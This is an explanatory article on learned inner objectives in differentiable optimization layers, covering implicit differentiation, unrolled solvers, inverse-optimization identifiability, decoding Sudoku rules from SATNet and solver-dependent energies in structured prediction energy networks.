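# What learned objectives inside differentiable optimization layers represent

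## How a network can contain an optimization problem, and what training tells it about the objective

An optimization layer is a part of a neural network that outputs the exact or approximate solution of an optimization problem, meaning the value that gives some function its lowest or highest result. An ordinary layer instead multiplies its input by learned weights and passes the result through a simple function. Researchers have built optimization layers for removing noise from signals, controlling machines, solving puzzles and dividing budgets. In many of them, training also sets the function that the layer optimizes.

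A person who writes a cost function for a delivery company adds up fuel and hours, and anyone can check the sum. A learned function comes from training, which usually adjusts it only so that the answers the search returns score well. The function may describe the task, or it may only steer one particular search procedure towards good outputs. The difference matters to anyone who wants to inspect the function, run a better search on it or apply it to new kinds of input. It also matters for mesa-objectives, the objectives that a trained network may pursue if it has itself become an optimizer.

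### Two levels of optimization

The inner objective E(y; x, θ) assigns a number to each candidate output y, given the input x and the learned parameters θ. The inner solver searches for the candidate with the lowest number and returns its result, ŷ. Each training example includes a right answer y∗, and the outer loss L(ŷ, y∗) measures how far ŷ is from it. Training changes θ to lower the average outer loss. Much of the literature calls E an energy, a score that should be low for good answers and high for bad ones. Maximizing a utility fits the same scheme, with E as the negative of the utility.

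Agrawal, Barratt and Boyd (2020), in *Learning Convex Optimization Models*, study the case where E is convex in y, meaning bowl-shaped, so that every local minimum is a global one. The class includes some very familiar models. The softmax function, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, is the solution of a small convex problem: find the distribution with the highest sum of expected score and entropy. In one of their experiments the layer removes noise from a signal x with the energy

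E(y; x, θ) = ‖M(x − y)‖² + λ‖Dy‖²

The M term penalizes distance from the noisy signal, the D term penalizes jumps between neighbouring entries, and training sets the matrix M and the weight λ. After training on 500 pairs, the model had a loss of 0.014 on new signals, compared with 0.090 for a standard smoother with only λ tunable.

### How to train the inner objective

The parameters θ affect the outer loss only through ŷ, so gradient-based training needs to know how ŷ moves when θ changes a little. Implicit differentiation gets this from the condition that holds at the minimum. If ŷ is an exact minimum and no constraint is in the way, the slope ∂E/∂y is zero there, and it stays zero as θ changes and ŷ moves along with it. Differentiating that condition gives

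dŷ/dθ = −(∂²E/∂y²)⁻¹ ∂²E/∂y∂θ

Multiplying by ∂L/∂ŷ then gives the gradient for training. The formula does not depend on how the solver found ŷ. When constraints bind, the same calculation starts from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the equations that characterize a constrained optimum. According to *Residual-Controlled Douglas--Rachford Splitting for Differentiable Solver Layers* (2026), Amos and Kolter's OptNet layer pioneered this approach for quadratic programs in 2017, and later software extended it to a broad class of convex problems.

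Unrolling does without the exact minimum. The solver takes a fixed number n of steps, for instance of gradient descent with step size η:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − η ∂E/∂y(yₜ; x, θ), with ŷ = yₙ

Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks, then runs backwards through all n solver steps as if they were n layers. *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling* (Domke, 2012) worked this out for gradient descent and two faster solvers, with the aim of reducing computation. Implicit differentiation assumes an exact solution, so a loose tolerance can make its gradient badly wrong, and a tight one requires a lot of computation. On a small image-denoising problem, the two faster solvers with 15 steps reached about the same test error as implicit differentiation, between 12.7 and 13.0 percent, and the better of the two needed far less computation. The number of steps has to be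 fixed because the output of a solver that stops at a convergence threshold can jump as θ changes, and it has no derivative where it jumps.

Belanger, Yang and McCallum (2017), in *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, used unrolling for energies with many local minima, where the result of an inexact search cannot be treated as the true minimum. Their training improves the results of one specific descent procedure. It lowers the loss at yₙ, wherever that lies, whereas implicit differentiation lowers the loss at the minimum of E. *Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (2025) notes that, for a given model, the unrolled gradient converges to the implicit one as n grows, and treats the number of steps as a trade-off between accuracy and computation. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) calls for enough steps to reach a stationary point, but also interprets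 unrolling as learning to optimize, since training tunes the method along with the objective. On that interpretation, some of the information in θ is about the method.

Contrastive training acts on the energies directly, without scoring the solver's output against y∗. It lowers E at the right answer and raises it at wrong ones. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, compare many losses of this kind, among them the hinge loss

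max(0, m + E(y∗; x, θ) − E(ȳ; x, θ))

where ȳ is the wrong answer with the lowest energy and m is the gap that training should open between them. The raising is essential in most architectures. A loss that only lowers the energy of right answers can reach a perfect score with an energy that is zero everywhere. Heights of E do enter the hinge loss, though only as differences, and LeCun and colleagues warn that such energies are in arbitrary units. For a system that only has to pick an answer, the right one needs the lowest energy and the others may have any energies above it.

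### What the outer loss can constrain

If the solver is exact, the outer loss depends on E only through the location of its minimum. Replacing E with g(E), where g is any smooth function with a positive slope, preserves the ranking of the candidates, so the location of the minimum and the outer loss stay the same. The training gradient also stays the same, because the slope of g multiplies both second derivatives in the implicit formula and cancels. Reshaping E away from the minimum has no effect on training either, as long as nothing falls below the minimum, so training does not determine whether E puts the second-best answer above or below the worst one.

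With gradient descent as the solver, the outer loss depends on E only through its slopes at the points y₀, …, yₙ₋₁ that the descent visits. Adding a constant to E therefore has no effect. Unlike with exact minimization, however, an increasing transformation of E can change the loss, because it can change the slopes and so the length of each step. Domke fixed the step size at 1 and let training set the effective step through the magnitude of E, so a steep energy in such a model may mean only that the solver needed long steps.

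A very small example shows how much room this leaves. Let the task be to copy a number, y∗ = x, and let the inner objective be the parabola E = (a/2)(y − bx)², which has curvature a and its minimum at bx. An exact solver returns bx, so the outer loss forces b = 1 and leaves a undetermined. Gradient descent from y₀ = 0 returns instead

yₙ = bx[1 − (1 − ηa)ⁿ]

With one step and ηa = 0.5, the outer loss is zero at b = 2, so the network copies every number perfectly even though its inner objective has its minimum at twice the right answer. More steps close this gap if the parabola's steepness is fixed, but training can reopen it by making the parabola flatter. With ten steps and ηa = 0.01, b = 10.46 still gives copies accurate to a few parts in ten thousand. *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method* (Amos and Yarats, 2019) reports the same effect in a trained energy network, whose ten steps of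 descent ended at points that were not necessarily minima. If the starting point y₀ differs from example to example, perfect copying requires b = 1 and ηa = 1, so the parabola is no longer ambiguous. The ambiguity therefore depends on training choices that have nothing to do with the task.

### One answer, many objectives

An exact solver removes the dependence on the path, but many objectives still fit. Let y = (u, v), with u and v each between 0 and 1, and suppose the layer minimizes the linear objective c·y. The minimum is at the corner (1, 1) for both c = (−2, −1) and c = (−1, −2). The first vector weights u twice as heavily as v and the second does the reverse, but no outer loss computed on the square can distinguish them. Adding the constraint u + v ≤ 1 forces a trade-off between u and v, and the solutions become (1, 0) and (0, 1), respectively.

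The geometry behind this comes from inverse optimization, a branch of operations research that infers an objective from observed decisions. Training an optimization layer on correct answers is the same problem, and Agrawal and colleagues describe their training method as a heuristic for it. Each constraint has a normal, a direction perpendicular to its boundary. At the corner (1, 1), the constraints u ≤ 1 and v ≤ 1 are active, and their normals, pointing into the square, are (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The corner is optimal exactly when c is a sum of these normals with nonnegative weights. These sums form a cone (the normal cone of the corner, up to a sign). Here the cone contains every c with no positive entry, which is a quarter of all directions.

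Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015), in *Inverse Optimization*, use linear programming duality to obtain the set of costs that fit, with the dual variables as the weights on the normals. They also require the absolute values of the entries of c to sum to 1. Without a constraint like this, c = 0 would fit everything, because every point is optimal under a zero cost. This is the same problem as the flat energy in contrastive training. The gap E(y∗) − min E is also used as a loss in both fields, where it is called the perceptron loss in the energy literature and the suboptimality loss in inverse optimization. It is zero for every c in the cone, so replacing the outer loss with it does not narrow the choice of c.

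More data of the same kind does not help either. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) proves that the cone at a corner has full dimension and stays the same however often one observes the decision. It also shows that if the feasible region is bounded by flat faces and the true cost comes from a continuous distribution, the optimum is a single corner with probability one. A linear objective with fixed constraints can therefore almost never be recovered from the decisions it produces, even when they are observed without noise.

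New constraints narrow the cone. The table shows the solutions for three cost vectors on the square and on two smaller regions, each made by adding one constraint to the square.

| Cost c | Unit square | With u + v ≤ 1 | With 5u + 2v ≤ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 1) |
| (−1, −2) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.6, 1) |
| (−3, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

If the true cost is (−2, −1), the answer on the square shows only that u and v are both worth having. The answer under u + v ≤ 1 shows that u is worth at least as much as v, and the answer under 5u + 2v ≤ 5 shows that u is worth at most two and a half times as much. The cost directions consistent with the answers span 90 degrees after the first, 45 after the second and about 23 after the third. Each constraint cuts this cone of directions along its own normal, so narrowing it to the true ratio of two takes constraints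 with many different slopes.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi, 2026) gives the general condition for identifying the parameters of an objective that is linear in them. Multiplying all the parameters by a positive number changes no decision, so the paper first fixes their overall scale. The remaining parameters are then identifiable if, for every wrong θ, there is a positive probability of observing an input on which it gives a different decision from the true θ. Under this condition and some regularity conditions, the paper's estimate converges to the true parameters as observations accumulate. The inputs may vary the constraints, the objective or both.

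In one such experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, a simulated agent divided a budget among ten uses according to a hidden utility function. Each of the 100 training examples had a new budget and new prices. Although random noise multiplied every allocation by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, the learned utility parameters were close to the true ones. In another experiment, they trained a model to imitate a controller that plans five steps ahead. Training nearly recovered the weights in the controller's cost function, and the model's error on new data was 0.066. An ordinary two-layer network, which has no inner objective, had an error of 0.071, so predictive accuracy alone barely distinguishes the two models.

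Both experiments gave the learner the correct form of the objective and left only some numbers to find. When E is a large neural network, different parameter settings can compute the same function, and nobody knows in advance whether any setting matches the task. Some researchers design the architecture to address this. For example, *Behavior Learning (BL)* (2026) describes layered optimization models whose parameter estimate is unique up to an equivalence class, under stated assumptions. Most systems with learned objectives have no such guarantee, but they can still predict well. Ahmadi and colleagues cite earlier work in which recovering the parameters requires an identifiability condition but predicting decisions well does not.

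### Four tests of a learned objective

A good outer loss is weak evidence that a learned objective represents its task, so this claim needs separate checks, and four are useful.

Learned parameters are legible if a person can read the task's rule from them. This is plausible for the denoising energy above, where λ sets the penalty on roughness, but much less so for a deep network. Even parameters with a clear place in a formula can mislead. Some unrolled solvers, for example, learn separate objective parameters for each step. According to the review *Deep Unfolding* (2025), these values offer some interpretability but need not have any formal relationship to the original objective.

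An objective E has correct minima if the right answers are minima of E. A quick way to detect a failure is to compare E at the right answer with E at the solver's output. If the output is wrong and has a lower value of E, the objective is at fault, and a better search will not fix it.

Solver independence requires that a different or stronger solver give answers at least as good on the same objective. One can test this by running ten times as many steps, changing the starting point or using another algorithm. *Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (Tao, Tong and Tan, 2026) discusses duality as a way to certify how close a computed solution is to the true optimum. Such a certificate shows how well the solver optimized E, but not whether the optimum of E is the right answer.

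Transfer is the demand that the objective still gives good answers off-distribution, on inputs, constraints or combinations unlike those in training.

An objective can pass some of these and fail others. The copying network with b = 2 copies every number correctly, even far outside its training range, as long as it keeps its one-step solver. But its minima are wrong, and with ten steps it returns almost 2x. A layer that has learned c = (−1, −2) when the truth is (−2, −1) has the correct minimum on the square, and any exact solver will find it, but the layer fails once the constraint u + v ≤ 1 is added. Its two parameters are easy to read, but someone reading them would wrongly conclude that v is the more valuable good.

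Correct minima do not guarantee solver independence either. If the right answer lies in a narrow minimum of E surrounded by shallow local minima, a solver that samples widely finds it, while plain descent gets stuck. Conversely, on the same square, every solver given the cost (1, 1) returns (0, 0), so the cost passes the solver test even though the answer is wrong. A legible objective can also produce poor answers, for example when it states the rules of a puzzle exactly but the puzzle is too large for the solver. And a network may pass every test except legibility if its objective has the right minima but is encoded in a million weights that nobody can interpret.

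A learned objective can transfer to new conditions without fully matching the true one, but how closely it must match depends on what changes. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, give the example of a planner who divides a city into police zones, weighing response times against officers' workload in a proportion that nobody else knows. Many proportions may explain the existing boundary. If demand grows evenly across the city, that boundary remains optimal, and the exact proportion hardly matters. If demand moves from one district to another, the best new boundary can depend on the proportion, so objectives that led to the same boundary before may now lead to different ones.

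## A logic layer that learns Sudoku: are the rules in its weights?

Sudoku is a convenient test for learned objectives because its rules are known, so researchers can compare them with what a layer has learned. A player completes a 9×9 grid so that each row, column and one of the nine 3×3 boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. A smaller version has a 4×4 grid, 2×2 boxes and the digits 1 to 4. The layer trains on pairs of unsolved and solved grids and is not given the rules.

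Amos and Kolter (2017) used 4×4 Sudoku in *OptNet*. Their layer solves a quadratic program over 64 numbers, one for each statement of the form "this cell contains this digit". The hints set the objective and training sets the equality constraints Ay = b, so any rules the layer learns must be in A and b. The network trained on 9,000 puzzles and solved new ones much better than a convolutional network did. Amos and Kolter write that it learned most of the correct constraints within three passes through the data, but their evidence is the loss and error curves on the puzzles, and they do not show the learned A. The matrix might have been hard to interpret, because many versions of A and b give the same solutions. They point out that multiplying a row of A and its entry of b by the same number changes no solution, and neither does mixing the rows of both with any invertible matrix.

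The paper also contains a learned matrix that is easy to interpret but denoises poorly. In a denoising experiment, the layer started from random numbers and had to learn which differences between signal entries to penalize. The learned matrix was mostly sparse, with neighbouring entries of opposite sign, much like the matrix in total variation denoising, a standard method that penalizes jumps. Its test error was 53.3, compared with 16.5 for the standard method and 29.8 for an ordinary network. Amos and Kolter attribute the high error to a solution that smooths too much.

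Later papers extended the Sudoku task to the full 9×9 grid. *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (2025) defines the rules as the learned A and b, but trains them only to reduce the distance between the layer's answers and the true ones. *LPGD* (2024) reports the percentage of true Sudoku constraints that the layer's answers violate, which does not check the learned constraints themselves.

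### From clauses to unit vectors

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a layer for MAXSAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false to satisfy as many clauses as possible. A clause joins variables or their negations with "or". If a means "the first cell contains a 4" and b means "the second cell contains a 4", the clause "not a or not b" forbids a 4 in both cells. A 9×9 Sudoku needs 729 such variables.

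The clause matrix S has a row for each clause and a column for each variable. An entry is 1 if the variable appears in the clause, −1 if its negation appears, and 0 if neither does. An extra column, filled with −1, is for a variable ⊤ that stands for truth.

True and false are discrete, so they give no useful gradient. SATNet replaces each variable with a vector vᵢ of length 1 in k dimensions. A vector that points along v⊤ means true and one that points the opposite way means false. In between, the angle gives the probability of true, arccos(−vᵢ·v⊤)/π. The layer then solves

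minimize ⟨SᵀS, VᵀV⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ vᵢ·vⱼ, subject to ‖vᵢ‖ = 1

where V has the vectors as its columns and cᵢⱼ is an entry of C = SᵀS.

The inner solver is coordinate descent. It fixes the vectors of the hints, starts the others at random and updates them one at a time:

gₒ = Σⱼ≠ₒ cₒⱼ vⱼ, then vₒ = −gₒ/‖gₒ‖

When the other vectors are held fixed, the objective depends on vₒ only through vₒ·gₒ, so the best unit vector points directly away from gₒ. According to Wang and colleagues, these updates provably reach the global optimum of the relaxed problem. But rounding that optimum to true and false values may not give the best assignment, so the layer solves the logical problem only approximately.

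Wang and colleagues train the layer by differentiating implicitly at the point where its updates converge. The outer loss compares the resulting probabilities with the solved grid. The entries of S can be any real numbers, so its rows need not be clauses. For Sudoku, the researchers gave S 600 rows and added 300 auxiliary variables with no assigned meaning, which act as working memory.

After training on 9,000 puzzles, SATNet solved 98.3 percent of 1,000 new ones, while the better of two convolutional networks solved 15.1 percent. When the researchers shuffled the boards' variables in a fixed way, SATNet again solved 98.3 percent and the convolutional networks solved none. Wang and colleagues concluded that the architecture "truly learns the rules of the game". The shuffled boards are weak evidence for this, because SATNet receives the board as a plain list with no information about neighbours,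 and shuffling the list only renames the variables. The experiment rules out reliance on the layout of the grid, but a layer with wrong or partial rules would do equally well on both versions.

### Why the clause matrix is the wrong thing to read

In *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) looked for the rules of Sudoku in a trained layer. They listed all 85,632 of the 4×4 puzzles that have a unique solution and no superfluous hint, and trained SATNet on nine tenths of them. It solved 99.89 percent of the rest.

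They first rounded S back to clauses, turning large entries into 1 or −1 and small ones into 0, and gave the clauses to an exact MAXSAT solver. They tried every possible threshold between large and small, and the solver did not solve a single test puzzle with any of them.

They also tried the reverse, writing the true rules of Sudoku into S. With these rules, SATNet solved only 53.95 percent of the test puzzles, far fewer than with the learned numbers, which nobody could interpret.

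Part of the explanation is that SATNet minimizes a sum of squares, one for each clause, rather than counting satisfied clauses. When every vector points along v⊤ or against it, each square is, up to a scale factor, (Σᵢ sᵢzᵢ)², where sᵢ is the clause's entry for variable i and zᵢ is 1 for true and −1 for false. This works well for a clause with two variables, where the square is 9 if the clause fails and 1 otherwise. It works less well for the clause "this cell contains a 1, a 2, a 3 or a 4". In a correct grid exactly one of the four is true, and the square is 9. If two are true, the square is only 1. By itself this clause therefore favours two digits in a cell, and the clauses that forbid two digits have to outweigh it.

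Li and colleagues give an example in which the rules cancel out completely. The parity function of two bits a and b returns c, which is true if exactly one of them is true. Four clauses define this function. The table shows how much each clause adds to the objective for a correct assignment, with all three variables false, and for an incorrect one, with all three true.

| Clause | Row of S (⊤, a, b, c) | Cost, all false (correct) | Cost, all true (incorrect) |
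|---|---|---|---|
| not a, or not b, or not c | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 4 | 16 |
| a, or b, or not c | −1, 1, 1, −1 | 4 | 0 |
| a, or not b, or c | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 4 | 0 |
| not a, or b, or c | −1, −1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 16 | 16 |

The incorrect assignment violates the first clause, so its term for that clause is 12 higher than the correct assignment's, but its terms for the other three clauses are each 4 lower, and the two totals are equal. Every assignment gives the same total, because any two columns of S have an inner product of zero and C is four times the identity matrix. The diagonal of C only multiplies vᵢ·vᵢ, which is always 1. The objective is therefore constant, and the layer cannot use the parity rule even though S encodes it perfectly.

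Rounding fails for a related reason. S affects the layer's answers only through C, and many matrices have the same C. If Q is orthogonal, then (QS)ᵀ(QS) = SᵀS, so S and QS give identical outputs. Multiplying by Q blends the rows, and a blend of clauses is generally not a clause. The outer loss is the same for all these matrices, so even perfect training need not produce the readable one. As with the cones of cost vectors that fit the same decisions, the ambiguity comes from the training signal, so more puzzles would not remove it.

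### Decoding C

Li and colleagues therefore read C instead. The product vᵢ·vⱼ is 1 when variables i and j have the same truth value and −1 when they have opposite values, so a positive entry cᵢⱼ penalizes agreement between them and a negative one rewards it. Converting the vectors back to true and false turns the objective into a list of weighted equalities, where each pair of variables with equal values adds −2cᵢⱼ to the score and the best assignment has the highest total.

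Ordinary rules can take this form too. For example, the rule against two 4s can be written as the same penalty w on each of the equalities a = b, a = ⊤ and b = ⊤. If a and b are both true, all three equalities hold and the penalty is 3w. In each of the three permitted cases, exactly one equality holds and the penalty is w. Li and colleagues prove that weighted equalities can express any rule of propositional logic, given enough auxiliary variables. When they wrote the true parity rules into C this way, SATNet solved the parity task perfectly.

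They converted the trained 4×4 layer's C into weighted clauses and passed them to Gurobi, a commercial exact solver, which solved every test puzzle. With the same objective, SATNet's own solver had missed about nine of some 8,500 puzzles, so those errors came from its search.

Li and colleagues then formally compared the decoded objective with the human rules, using two definitions of equivalence. The weaker one covers puzzles with exactly one solution and requires that solution to be the only optimum of the decoded objective. They checked the minimal puzzles and found that this held. It therefore also holds for puzzles with extra hints, because a correct extra hint rules out candidate solutions but never the correct one. The stronger definition also covers grids with several solutions and requires every optimum to be a valid solution. There are too many such grids to check one by one, so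 they looked for a threshold score with all valid grids above it and all invalid grids below. They could verify this only after adding by hand the rule that no cell contains more than one digit.

The 4×4 objective thus has correct minima on all puzzles with a unique solution, and a stronger solver gives better answers. But the objective is hard to read. Each pair of variables can produce three clauses, so a C without zeros gives more than 6,000 clauses for the 4×4 game, even before any auxiliary variables. A computer can check this list against the rules, but a person could hardly discover Sudoku by reading it. Li and colleagues also trained a variant that learns C directly and sets small entries to zero. About 53 percent of its entries were zero, and its accuracy was 99.90 percent. When they added the rule against two digits in a cell to its weights, its own approximate solver got every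 test puzzle right. The exact solver had not needed the added rule, so the extra terms seem to have made the search easier.

A much shorter description comes from the symmetries of the game. Swapping two digits throughout a solved grid, or two rows within the same band of three, leaves the grid valid. Lim, Oh and Yang (2022), in *Learning Symmetric Rules with SATNet*, noticed that many entries of C take similar values early in training. They wrote an algorithm that searches C for such patterns, and after ten passes through the data it recovered the full symmetry group of 9×9 Sudoku in all ten trials. In line with this, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, relabelled the digits in the inputs of a trained layer and found that it performed identically without retraining.

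With these symmetries imposed, C has only 18 free numbers. The entry for two statements, such as "this cell contains a 3" and "that cell contains a 5", can depend only on whether the digits are equal and whether the rows, and likewise the columns, are the same, in the same band or in different bands. That gives 2 × 3 × 3 combinations, six of which break the rules. The 18-number version solved 99.2 percent of puzzles, compared with 97.9 percent for SATNet with 300 auxiliary variables and 88.1 percent for SATNet with none. On a second task, filling in missing colours on a Rubik's cube, the algorithm found only some of the symmetries, and Lim and colleagues report that the entries of C for the missing part were hard to group.

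### The full-size game

The evidence for the 9×9 game is weaker. SATNet scored 88.30 percent in Li and colleagues' experiments, which removed a feature of the original set-up that forced each cell to hold exactly one digit. The decoded formula had hundreds of thousands of clauses, and after hours of computation two exact solvers had neither verified it nor found a counterexample. Li and colleagues instead compared scores under the decoded objective, with the auxiliary variables held fixed. Each time SATNet gave a wrong answer, the true solution scored strictly higher. This shows that the search missed a better answer, but not that the true solution is the best one overall.

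SATNet also does worse on harder puzzles. A Sudoku needs at least 17 hints to have a unique solution, and the puzzles in SATNet's original data have 36 on average. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues, 2025) reports that SATNet solves 95.1 to 99.8 percent of the original puzzles but only about 86 percent of those with 17 hints. The rules are the same in both cases, so an exact solver with the right objective would solve every puzzle in both sets. The scores alone do not show whether the drop comes from the search or the learned objective.

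Defresne and colleagues designed a model whose rules are easier to extract. A small neural network receives the positions of two cells and outputs a 9×9 table of costs, one for each pair of digits they might contain. A penalty pushes unnecessary costs towards zero. The model learns to predict each cell of a solved grid from other cells, and an exact solver is used only after training. They extract hard rules by going through the costs from the largest down and forbidding each pair of values that never occurs in the training grids, until a contradiction appears. From 100 training grids, the method recovered exactly the 810 pairs of cells that must differ, and the model solved all 1,000 test puzzles, each with 17 hints.

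In their first attempt, the model predicted each cell from all the others. The row rules were enough for this, since the other eight digits in a row determine the missing one. Once the model had learned them, the loss was close to zero and the gradient for the column and box rules vanished. It therefore didn't learn those rules, and it failed completely on real puzzles, where most of a row may be empty. Hiding ten randomly chosen cells from each prediction made the other rules necessary, and the model learned them all. The grids were the same in both versions, so which rules the objective contained depended on which ones helped reduce the loss. The design also built in the assumptions that rules concern pairs of cells, that position matters and that most pairs are unrelated.

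*Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints* (2024) recovers a different set of rules, each of which constrains how many variables in a group are true. After the method removes redundant rules, 324 remain. They match one to one the requirements that each cell hold one digit and that each row, column and box contain every digit once. These 324 counting rules define the same game as the 810 pairwise rules, so even Sudoku has no single correct set of parameters to look for.

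### Learning what the digits look like

In a harder version of the task, the hints are images of handwritten digits. A convolutional network reads them and passes its guesses to SATNet, and both train together. Wang and colleagues reported that the system solved 63.2 percent of boards and presented this as learning the rules directly from pictures.

*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2020) found that the training had included the image labels. The outer loss covered the whole solved grid, including the cells given as hints. SATNet passes its input straight through for those cells, so the loss directly taught the image network which digit each picture showed. When Chang and colleagues removed the hint cells from the loss, accuracy fell to 0 percent in all ten runs, and the image network recognized digits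 no better than chance. The same change made no difference when the inputs were symbols, so the results on ordinary Sudoku stand.

Even with the labels, eight of their ten runs failed. Topan and colleagues traced these failures to an error in the gradient code and to the path by which the gradient reached the image network. After correcting both, they measured 66.5 percent. *A Solver-Free Framework for Scalable Learning in Neural ILP Architectures* (2022) reports 17.8 percent for SATNet on its own image puzzles.

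The layer had not learned to link pictures to symbols. The rules of Sudoku alone cannot supply this link, because any consistent renaming of the digits satisfies them equally well. It has to come from the labels of the empty cells, and the layer can use those only if it already has some idea of the rules. To get around this, Topan and colleagues first sorted the images into nine groups without labels, with about 95 percent accuracy. They then trained SATNet with a loss that accepts any one-to-one naming of the groups, read off the naming that best fitted the solved cells, and continued with ordinary training. Trained this way, without any labels for the hints, the system solved 64.8 percent of boards. The method worked only if the initial grouping was at least about 88 percent accurate, and four of ten grouping runs fell short.

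SATNet also performs poorly when digits are misread. When Topan and colleagues put one wrong hint into a symbolic puzzle, accuracy fell from 96.6 percent to 3.2 percent if the board still had a solution and to zero if it did not. The layer holds its hints fixed, so its learned rules cannot correct them. In the image version of Defresne and colleagues' model, a digit reading only adds penalties to the objective, so the solver can override it. The image network alone read every hint correctly in roughly 70 percent of the grids, but the full system solved 92 to 93 percent, again without labels for the hints. When the rules are known in advance, a system can also impose them directly. *Casper* (2026) does this on SATNet's image puzzles by adjusting a solver's predictions to satisfy all 27 rows, columns and boxes, and it recovers from almost 95 percent of the image network's errors.

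## An energy network trained through ten steps of gradient descent

SATNet's objective has a fixed form, and its solver provably reaches the optimum of the relaxed problem. By contrast, when the inner objective is a deep neural network, its energy can take almost any shape, with many local minima, and the usual solver is a short run of gradient descent that may stop before reaching any of them.

Belanger and McCallum (2015), in *Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, introduced networks of this kind, known as SPENs, for tasks whose answer has many parts that depend on one another. Their main example is multi-label classification, such as deciding which of many tags apply to an image. One network turns the input x into features F(x). A second network takes the features and a candidate answer y, which has a number between 0 and 1 for each label, and returns the energy. In their experiments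 the energy has two parts:

E(y; x) = Σᵢ yᵢ bᵢᵀF(x) + cᵀg(Cy)

The first part scores each label separately, and the second scores combinations of labels. Each row of C takes a sum of the labels with learned weights and adds a constant, and g is a simple nonlinear function. For example, a row might compute "indoor" plus "outdoor" minus 1. If g is zero for negative numbers and rises for positive ones, this row adds energy only when both labels are on. Belanger and McCallum present C as a way to find which labels interact, so they intended at least this part of the energy to be interpretable.

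A SPEN makes a prediction by running gradient descent on E from an initial guess, then rounding the result if the task needs yes-or-no labels. This works for any differentiable energy, but it finds a local minimum at best.

### Why researchers train through the solver

Belanger and McCallum trained their networks with a form of the contrastive hinge loss in which the required gap Δ grows with how wrong the candidate y is:

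max(0, Δ(y, y∗) − E(y; x) + E(y∗; x))

The loss uses the candidate that violates this requirement most, and gradient descent has to find it. If the search misses every violation, the loss is zero and the example contributes nothing to training. Low-energy areas that the search never visits have no effect on the loss, as Belanger and McCallum note, following LeCun and Huang. They do no harm while the same search makes the predictions, but a stronger search could end up in one.

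In *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, Belanger, Yang and McCallum report that this training was unstable on harder tasks. They switched to unrolling, which Domke had developed for simpler energies, so that the outer loss would reflect errors in the search and training could correct them. They see it as an advantage that the resulting energy is precisely tuned to one search procedure.

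Predictions improved on noisy images from a depth camera, where their best network reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40.4 decibels (higher is better), compared with 36.3 for an earlier unrolled system and 37.0 for an ordinary convolutional network. The researchers also tested semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence. On newspaper text like that in training, the SPEN scored 80.7 and a model without the learned interactions scored 80.0. On text from a different source, the SPEN scored lower than the simpler model, 69.4 to 69.9. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since the interaction terms add many parameters.

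The denoising experiments also suggest that a network can predict well without reaching a minimum of its energy. Networks trained and run with three steps did better than networks trained and run with 20, whose outputs were often too smooth. The researchers suggest that a shallow unrolled network may be easier to train, and that stopping early may favour plausible images. They concede that with so few steps the network may no longer be minimizing its energy at all, but they accept this if the predictions are accurate. They also found it important to run a network with the same number of steps used to train it.

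Domke had obtained a similar result on ordinary photographs. A model trained through ten solver steps reached 28.39 decibels, while an earlier model trained with full minimization reached 27.86. Domke credits most of the gains over earlier work to training that required less computation, which made more filters and more steps practical, though the earlier model in this comparison had filters of the same number and size.

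### A parabola trained through ten steps

The parabola from the copying task shows what such training can do to an energy. Let the right answer be 1 and let E = (a/2)(y − b)², with curvature a and its minimum at b. Gradient descent from y₀ = 0 with step size η = 0.1 returns after n steps

yₙ = b[1 − (1 − ηa)ⁿ]

With a = 1, ten steps cover 65.1 percent of the way to b, so training has to set b = 1/0.651 = 1.535 for the output to be 1. With the same b, a hundred steps return 1.535.

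A different outer loss would not help, as long as it scores only the tenth step. Written out, the output is

y₁₀ = y₀ − η[E′(y₀) + E′(y₁) + … + E′(y₉)]

where E′ is the slope of E. The slope at y₁₀, which would show whether the descent has come to rest, is missing from the sum. Squared error, absolute error and any other function of y₁₀ and y∗ take the same value for every energy whose ten slopes add up to −10. The table shows four parabolas that meet this condition.

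| Curvature a | b | Output after 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.001 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.535 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| 0.1 | 10.46 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 6.63 |
| −1 | −0.627 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 3.59 | 8,646 |

The last parabola opens downwards, with a peak at −0.627 and no minimum, but gradient descent from 0 moves downhill and passes 1 on the tenth step. Its outer loss is as low as that of the first parabola, whose minimum is almost exactly right. Running the trained network for twenty steps instead of ten immediately distinguishes the four parabolas.

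The error also matters when combining energies. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, a tutorial by Dai and Du (2026), describes every energy-based model by three choices: the energy, the procedure that searches it and the method of learning. Dai and Du count it as a major benefit that separately learned energies can be added to satisfy several requirements at once. Suppose two networks have each learned the parabola with a = 1 and b = 1.535, so that each returns 1.0 after ten steps. Their sum has the same minimum but twice the curvature, so ten steps on it return 1.535 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 1.37. The sum gives a different answer from the one both networks give because each learned energy partly reflects the search procedure, which the tutorial lists as a separate choice.

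### The same failure in a neural network

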